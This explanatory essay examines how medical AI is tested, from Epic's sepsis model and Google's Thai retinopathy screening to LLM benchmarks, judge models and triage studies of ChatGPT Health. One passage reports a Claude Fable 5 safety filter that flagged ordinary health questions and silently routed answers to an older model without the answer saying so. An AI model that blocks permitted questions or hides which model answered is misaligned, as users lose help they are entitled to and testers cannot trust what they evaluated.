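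Labels also determine when a disease counts as having begun. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore warn several hours before that point and still be later than a good doctor. The revised model's median warning ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems.

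### Inputs that reflect clinicians' suspicion

The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the patient later meets the definition of sepsis. In a study of old records this looks like a successful prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs.

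*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The researchers noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers then recalculated the model's performance using only scores from before certain points in the stay.

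| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appeared to perform well when it could use data from the whole stay, but its AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing, in the period when a warning would have been most useful.

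Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. Any model has a harder task early in a stay, when the record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders and relied on vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though by less than Epic's. Orders are also an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, since the doctor may request a blood test for another reason. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits in clinical practice (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

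The revised version seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. At the four health systems, its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted just scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found little or no decline when they left out scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But with the Sepsis-3 definition, leaving out scores from after the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

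### Local workflow

A model also depends on what staff do and when. In the first hour after a patient arrives, the revised Epic model is unreliable unless a complete blood count result is available. On Epic's advice, the four-site study left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no result yet, so the AUCs in the table above don't include them. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, so the same software can leave very different numbers of patients without a usable warning.

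Google encountered a more visible version of this problem in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for grading, which took up to ten weeks. Google's software could detect diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes. It also had a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets the European legal requirements for sale.

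*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of nurses using the system at 11 Thai clinics and interviews with them. To protect its accuracy, the software rejected photographs below a certain quality. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, gives a range of 8% to 39%. In the IDx-DR trial, where staff could fall back on eye drops, only about 4% of the people who completed the procedures lacked adequate pictures.

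When the software rejected a picture, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses were frustrated because they could see no sign of disease in the rejected pictures, and they spent time retaking or editing them. The software also ran on remote servers, so clinics with slow internet connections had long queues. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

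During the study, the researchers stopped automatically referring every patient whose picture was rejected and instead asked eye specialists to review the picture alongside the patient's records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This avoided some unnecessary journeys, but it made the system rely again on the specialists, who were in short supply.

The software recognised disease well. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, studied it in 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same pictures, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. A test of accuracy alone would not have revealed that many patients would leave the clinic with no answer.

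### Why researchers could measure these failures

The Epic model produces a single score at a time, and the hospital's software stores each score with a timestamp. Researchers can write a definition of sepsis as a database query, find which patients met it and when, and compare the results with the stored scores, all without reading every record. Dutta and colleagues checked their queries on 35 randomly chosen patient records and then applied them to all 198,494 encounters. If people disagree about the definition, researchers can rerun the analysis with another. In Thailand, too, the team could count the rejected pictures and have specialists grade the photographs.

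Looking up the outcome also has weaknesses. In these studies, a patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a case that everyone missed doesn't appear. Once staff can see the alarms, an alarm may prompt the orders that turn a patient into a recorded case, which makes the model look more accurate. This is one reason monitoring a model after purchase is harder than testing it in the background.

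The Michigan study, which its researchers described as the first independent validation, appeared three years after the model's release. In an editorial published with it, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) argued that health systems should employ data scientists to evaluate such models locally. They also worried that more complex models might make local validation impossible. The revised Epic model is considerably more complex than the original formula, but hospitals could test it in the same way because it still produces a single score for an outcome they can look up.

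## Can a language model be tested the same way?

A general-purpose language model doesn't fully meet any of the conditions that tests of narrow models, such as Epic's sepsis model, rely on. Narrow models meet these conditions so easily that few people mention them. The maker of a narrow model knows what the input looks like, what the product is for and who will use it. Each case has one correct answer. The same input always gives the same output, and the version on sale is the one that passed the test.

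### The conditions behind a narrow test

A few hundred patients can fairly represent the photographs that a retinopathy screener will receive in clinics, but a language model accepts any text, including very long records. Wisedocs, a company that makes AI tools for reviewing medical claims, describes one test in *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work*. It built the test from ten invented patient histories, each containing 50 to 150 visit summaries and totaling 25,000 to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). No sample of such records could include every possible combination of drug, date and diagnosis.

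A language model's purpose is equally open-ended. The *Healthcare & Medical Index*, a composite score from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers tasks as different as suggesting diagnoses for a returning patient and calculating how many millilitres of a medicine to give a child. A regulator would expect a separate claim and reference standard for each task.

The makers of IDx-DR also knew who would operate it and could train them. A language model may get the same question from a cardiologist and a worried parent, and only the cardiologist would notice a wrong dose. Trials with users are the only way to find out whether each acts safely on the answer.

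Many of the questions have no single correct answer. The first version of Wisedocs' test scored models against answers that people had written and checked. Some responses failed because they left out a detail in the reference answer, even though everything they stated was true. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* explains that the company now judges accuracy against the patient's record and scores omissions separately. Reference answers can also be wrong. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, mentions that some newer models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers.

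A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a set of probabilities, usually with some randomness, so two identical requests can produce different text. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), another large set of medical benchmarks, used a temperature of zero. But doctors and patients often use models with the randomness left on. A model that misreads a certain dose on one run in twenty will pass a single test of that case 95% of the time.

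Testers can even struggle to tell which model gave an answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a safety filter that could pass a question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in the company's coding tool, a separate log recorded the switch but the answer didn't mention it, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored. A filter can also change while the model keeps its name. The website Noqta (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced new rules for Fable 5's biology filter, which had been flagging ordinary health questions, and that these handovers fell by about 85%. A hospital that tested the model in July would therefore have tested a noticeably different product from the one available after the change.

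### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a tester runs n independent cases and sees no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because the tester could have been lucky. The probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

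The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule works when n is above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a disaster as proof of safety.

To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs it to pass 3,000 tests without a failure. If the model fails one test, the tester needs about 4,700 tests in total.

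A hospital might want this assurance for each of 50 tasks in each of six patient groups, such as children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease. That makes 300 combinations. At 3,000 outputs per combination, experts would have to score 900,000 outputs. If each took ten minutes, the work would take 150,000 hours, or about 83 people working full time for a year, and the results would apply to only one version of the model. Fifty tasks is a modest number, as Bedi and colleagues listed 121 with the help of 29 clinicians.

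Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 80 failures across the roughly 80,000 tasks that Duke's staff gave Scout. That might be tolerable if the failures were clumsy sentences, but not if they were tenfold overdoses.

The total of 900,000 is too pessimistic because it treats every combination as independent, when many tasks draw on the same skills. A model that reads medication lists correctly when it writes discharge summaries will probably also read them correctly when it writes referral letters, so a tester can pool some of the results. But it is hard to know which tasks are alike. When Bedi and colleagues tested nine models in 2025, average scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes and from 0.53 to 0.63 for administrative work.

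A tester can also draw cases at random from real use. Then 3,000 results without a failure are enough to show that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the requests people actually make. But this is an average, so the model could still fail every time on a task that makes up one request in 2,000, which would be dangerous if that task were calculating chemotherapy doses. The usual remedy is to test dangerous tasks more heavily than their share of use. Full testing of the 20 riskiest combinations would take 60,000 outputs, which is still a lot but far fewer than 900,000.

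The largest saving would come from letting software do the scoring. Bedi and colleagues estimate that running nine models through all 35 of their benchmarks, including the automated grading, costs at most about $11,700. But a grader that misses failures weakens the guarantee. If it catches a share s of the failures, n clean results only support an upper bound of 3 / (n × s) on the failure rate. With a grader that catches half of them, 3,000 clean results support a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the tester needs 6,000 to get back to 1 in 1,000. To find s, the tester also has to compare the automated grader with experts.

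### How graders score free text

The oldest automated method counts how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. This works badly in medicine, where "evidence of cancer" and "no evidence of cancer" share almost all their words. Clinicians can instead read each answer and give it an overall mark, but this is slow, and two clinicians may value different things.

Many recent benchmarks use a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. In a hypothetical example, a patient describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm. A reply earns 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and it loses 8 for suggesting that the patient wait. A reply that recommends the ambulance but doesn't ask about other symptoms scores 10 out of 15, or 67%.

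The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors. To check the scoring, OpenAI had doctors judge whether sample answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In each case, usually two doctors judged one answer against one criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

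Differences between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient doctors would barely reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Missing information or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark writers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving more context, although missing information and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of it.

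### Models as judges

Doctors can't mark millions of answers, so most benchmarks have another language model apply the rubric. OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other (55% to 75% of the time in both cases).

Later checks have been less reassuring. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five possible judges with doctors on 6,853 HealthBench judgements. The doctors marked 77% of the criteria as met. GPT-5's figure was almost 19 points lower, while the largest open models marked more criteria as met than the doctors did. Overall agreement is a misleading measure here, because a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the doctors 77% of the time. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, also found GPT-5.1,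 a newer OpenAI model, stricter than either of two groups of experts.

A consistently strict judge can still rank models in the right order, but a hospital can't use its scores to work out how often a model fails. Judges also have biases unrelated to medicine. Earlier research that Wisedocs summarises found that they tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers from their own family of models.

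Some testers try to cancel out such habits by averaging several judges. Bedi and colleagues used three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the panel's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The researchers concluded that the panel could stand in for clinicians. That seems premature because they checked only 56 answers and the 95% interval for the panel's figure ran from 0.10 to 0.69. On notes of patient visits, the panel's agreement was 0.31, lower than both the clinicians' 0.46 and the 0.45 achieved by a simple count of shared words. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges helped little. It recommends checking a judge against doctors separately for each criterion.

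Clearer instructions make judge models agree more with one another. Wisedocs found that its Claude judge tended to reward a convincing overall account, while its GPT-5.5 judge penalised small omissions. After the company rewrote its instructions and told the judges to check claims against the record, their agreement on accuracy in a calibration sample rose from 12.9% to 62.3%. The increase doesn't show that either judge became more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made judge models agree more with one another but not with people.

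Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can miss a dangerous mistake if no criterion covers it. In the chest pain example, the reply would still score 67% if it also recommended a hundred times the right dose of aspirin. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took a model's answers to benchmark questions, used a second model to insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and false reassurance. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

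The most common result was that the original answer and the version with inserted errors got the same score. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The result for HealthBench was 0.599. Wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed that a wrong dose could change treatment. This is probably because a doctor writing a rubric can't anticipate every wrong number a model might produce. The inserted errors may differ from those that models make on their own, and some of the original answers may already have contained mistakes. Still, a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer is free of serious errors.

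Looking up each claim in outside sources can catch errors that the rubric misses. When Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally, the method caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct. A hospital that used this method would need experts to review more than half of all answers.

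### What the benchmarks contain

MedHELM covers the widest range of work. Its 121 tasks fall into 22 groups, from planning treatment to scheduling. Each group has at least one benchmark, but 15 have only one, so a model's score for a whole area of hospital work may depend on a single dataset. MedHELM includes real patient records. Bedi and colleagues cite a review that found such records in only 5% of medical evaluations of language models.

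OpenAI followed HealthBench with *HealthBench Professional*, which uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as advice on a patient's care, documentation and research. At least three doctors worked on each rubric. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, compared with 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder (*OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). OpenAI chose the conversations partly because its own models found them difficult, so the scores don't show how often the model or the doctors would succeed in ordinary practice. The rubrics also average only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench, and Farrow and colleagues found that the rubrics were hardly better than chance at separating original answers from those with inserted errors. GPT-5.4 could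 therefore have met more of the criteria than the doctors did and still made more dangerous mistakes than they did.

The Wisedocs test, which Artificial Analysis now runs independently, is a better measure of how models handle long records. An answer passes if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the best model, with a pass rate of 43.9%. GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest score for accuracy alone, at 98.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest for completeness alone, at 64.8%. The leading models rarely contradict the record, but they often leave out something the question required. In a summary for a doctor who hasn't read the record, an omission can be as harmful as an error and is harder to notice.

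These percentages come from a small test. When Wisedocs described it in August, it had 60 questions, each run three times, so 98.9% would mean about two inaccurate answers in 180. The repeated runs aren't independent, and by the 3/n rule even a perfect result on 60 different questions would show only that the error rate is below about 5%. The patients are also invented, and their histories are tidy summaries without the copied and contradictory notes of a real record.

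Composite scores are even harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis's health index, at 58. General tests make up half the index's weight, including one on business documents and another on customer support and operations. The index may be useful for comparing models, but a score of 58 doesn't correspond to any rate of success or harm in patients.

### Old questions and new wording

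A model may have read a test question and its answer during training. It can then score well from memory but fail on a patient whose case differs slightly. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering* (2025) notes that medical board exams rely mainly on textbook knowledge, which was probably in the training data. Outsiders can rarely measure how much test material a model has seen, because companies seldom publish their training data. Changing the questions gives an indirect check. Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options in one set of exam questions and added an extra wrong option, and scores fell, most of all for smaller models. The drop could be due to memorised answers or shaky knowledge.

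The main protection is to keep test questions private. Bedi and colleagues kept 14 of their 35 datasets private, partly for this reason, and Wisedocs withheld its hardest questions. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. By 2025, leading models scored about 99% on MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions. At that level, a test can't distinguish a good model from a better one, and some of the remaining errors may be faults in the answer key. Not every test has reached this point, however. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, its leading model in 2025, scored 95.7% on the HealthBench criteria that at least two doctors had validated, but only 46.2% on a set of especially hard conversations.

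Small changes in presentation can affect scores too. Warner and colleagues ran multiple-choice tests three times, twice with the answers in a new order. On one small benchmark, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 percentage points apart. When they repeated the test without changing the order, the gap was only 2 points, so most of the variation came from the order, not chance. For GPT-5.1 the gap was 5 points with reordering and 3 without, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 5 and 2. All three models have newer successors, which may be more consistent, but patients' wording varies far more than the order of four options.

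When Wisedocs mixed unrelated medical and insurance forms into its patient histories, accuracy fell only slightly, with the largest effect on smaller models. In a long conversation, a model also has to keep track of corrections and its own earlier statements. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans heavily towards single questions, and HealthBench scores only one reply per conversation. Neither would show whether a model still takes account of a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned forty messages earlier.

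### Testing by sample, or narrowing the product

Examiners test a doctor on a sample of cases, not on every disease in every kind of patient, and infer from the results how the doctor will handle the rest. On this view, testing a language model separately on each of a table's 300 cells holds it to a stricter standard than any person has to meet.

Research on doctors supports testing on a sample of cases, provided the sample is large. Borgohain and Mariathas describe a long-standing finding, called case specificity, that a doctor's performance on one case poorly predicts performance on the next. In a study of 6,342 medical students, about 80% of the error variation arose at the level of individual questions. An examiner therefore learns more from many short cases than from a few long ones. This approach suits language models well because they can answer thousands of cases in an afternoon.

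A good test result reveals less about a model than about a doctor. An examiner can assume that a doctor who manages heart failure well can also add up a day's tablets. Bedi and colleagues found that models which did well on medical knowledge did worse at calculating values from patient notes and assigning billing codes, so a tester has to sample easy tasks as well as hard ones. A model's weakness can also affect every hospital that uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients, although its maker can fix it everywhere at once.

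The other reply is to test a narrower product. Companies rarely sell a bare model. They add a wrapper, software that supplies instructions, selects the documents the model reads, restricts what users can request and checks the output. A wrapper can change performance a great deal. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional inside OpenAI's clinician product but 48.1 without it. A test of either the bare model or the product can therefore be a poor guide to the other.

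Restricting a language model to one task restores several of the conditions that make a narrow model testable. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that only drafts discharge summaries for adults after hip replacement. The input, purpose and users are known. Showing that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 drafts with no serious errors. At ten minutes per draft, experts would need 500 hours to review them, which the maker could afford. The experts would still have to agree on what counts as a serious error, and the maker would need a contract that stops the supplier from changing the underlying model without notice. But hospitals buy general-purpose models largely because staff can ask them anything. If the maker adds an open text box to the tool, the 3,000 drafts provide little evidence about how it would answer a surgeon's question about a drug dose.

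## What do independent tests of medical language models show?

Benchmark scores give little information about how a particular product behaves when someone acts on its advice, so researchers have tested products and models on written cases, with volunteers who sought help for an invented illness, and in clinics with real patients.

### The ChatGPT Health study

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records and health apps (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing its advice on how urgently to seek care (triage). They logged the underlying model as GPT-5-mini in its "thinking" mode. They published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

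Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes (short written cases) across 21 fields of medicine, using 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three doctors independently judged how urgent each vignette was. They settled on a single correct level for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

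The researchers gave each vignette to the tool 16 times. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that might sway the judgement (such as someone playing down the symptoms), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. The prompt demanded one of four letters as the answer, and told the tool to choose even if it would normally ask questions first. This produced 960 responses. For the 30 vignettes with a single correct level, the results were:

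| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, though Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it sent none of those patients to the emergency department. For vignettes with two acceptable triage levels, 96% of its answers matched one of them.

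The figure for emergencies comes from only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood. The tool under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In a report published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, a reviewer objected that this was a small basis for its main claim. The researchers then added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. The tool gave the right advice in all 128 responses to these. Pooling the six illnesses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often the tool would fail in real emergencies, because the researchers chose the illnesses and real patients have them in different proportions.

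The same reviewer pointed out that the 960 responses were not independent tests, since most of the variations hardly affected the answers. If the 64 emergency responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 52% rate would run from about 40% to 63%. The true uncertainty is much larger, because the rate was 88% for one illness and 16% for the other.

The asthma result is still worrying. In the version with objective data, the patient had used an inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide. The tool's explanations described the raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but they also called the patient's ability to speak in full sentences reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

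Objective data reduced the over-triage rate among patients who needed only home care from 95% to 34%. The swaying remarks had an effect only when two triage levels were acceptable. In those cases, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3% to 13% with the remarks. About half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. Race and gender had no significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out a substantial one.

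They also checked whether ChatGPT Health showed its banner with a crisis line number, which is supposed to appear when a user may be at risk of suicide. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, it appeared every time when laboratory results were left out and never when they were included. Overall, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the person had identified a method of self-harm, and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they had not. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), but these counts suggest that they were erratic.

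### Did the answer format cause the result?

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Medical Economics reports that the company argued, more specifically, that the tool is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The company added that only a limited number of people could use it at that point. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, had argued that the tool was unlikely to do better with real patients than with tidy vignettes, because real patients leave things out.

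Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested part of this dispute in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the 60 original vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. They kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both. Two language models converted the free-text answers into the four triage levels.

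| Question | Answer | Within the accepted range, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer rules removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The answer format affects the measured rate, and free text made the emergency results look worse. In an earlier version of the paper, based on 17 new scenarios, requiring models to answer with a letter seemed to cause the failures. On the asthma case in that set, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to give a letter, but recommended it in all 25 free-text answers. Two of the other four models showed the same pattern, and both Claude models were right every time in either format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since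 withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation prevents triage failures.

The free-text answers help explain the 50%. All the answers that counted as under-triage were just one level too low. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised patients to check their glucose, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. The judges had to assign this plan a single level, and were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. About 60% of all free-text answers were similarly conditional on something the patient would have to check or report. A doctor on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe, and did not agree that the asthma case required emergency care.

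OpenAI is therefore right that one forced answer is a poor measure of triage, and the 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. But the re-test doesn't show that the product is safe. The Macquarie team couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested models through the interface that software developers use. They also stopped every exchange after one reply, so they didn't test the follow-up questions that OpenAI's defence relies on. In every format, the models rated asthma without objective data as less than an emergency in most runs. The re-test also provides no evidence about the crisis banner, which is a feature of the product.

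### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

Other models make different mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 invented psychiatric cases. For each case, the chatbot received one message containing every fact it needed. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%, 95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time by one level. About 97% of all errors overstated the urgency.

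Overall accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% across the chatbots. Accuracy was lowest, at 20%, for people who needed an assessment within a week. In the other study, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of its scale and worst at the ends. The two studies used different illnesses, prompts and models, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

The reference standard was also less certain than a single correct level suggests. Fifty clinicians rated the cases, and pairs who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Microsoft, which has its own health chatbot, paid for these ratings and employs two of the authors.

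### What happens when people use the model

All these tests gave the model the relevant facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a person without medical training has to supply those facts.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants had to decide what to do and name the conditions that influenced their choice.

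The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario. Much of that success disappeared in two steps:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

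The first loss occurred partly because people left out important details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant later added to it in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

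The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model. Participants with a model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models alone, given complete information, averaged only 56.3%.

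Because the researchers assigned people at random, the comparison is good evidence that access to these models didn't help with this task. It is weaker evidence about illness at home, because the participants were acting out a written case and couldn't notice a new symptom or check whether their neck was stiff. They also had no personal stake in the answer.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how participants fared. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients got better and less varied results than real participants, and their results only weakly matched those of the real participants. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could easily miss failures that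 occur with real people.

Better models might ask for the missing details. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, argues from this study and the ChatGPT Health study that chatbots need to get much better at drawing out information that patients don't realise is relevant. Finding out whether newer models do this would take another trial with people, because exam scores don't measure it.

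### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

A clinician can give a model better information than a patient can and is better placed to judge its advice, but that doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

The results were better at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines Penda's tool, AI Consult, over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and see patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints.

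AI Consult runs in the background of the record software. When the clinician finishes an entry, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to read, or red for a possible safety problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing but still makes the final decision.

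Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians. Independent doctors then reviewed visit notes from both groups for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits is a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. Given the 16% relative reduction, this implies that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%. The same calculation implies that treatment errors fell from about 55% to 48%. Korom and colleagues estimate that using the tool throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

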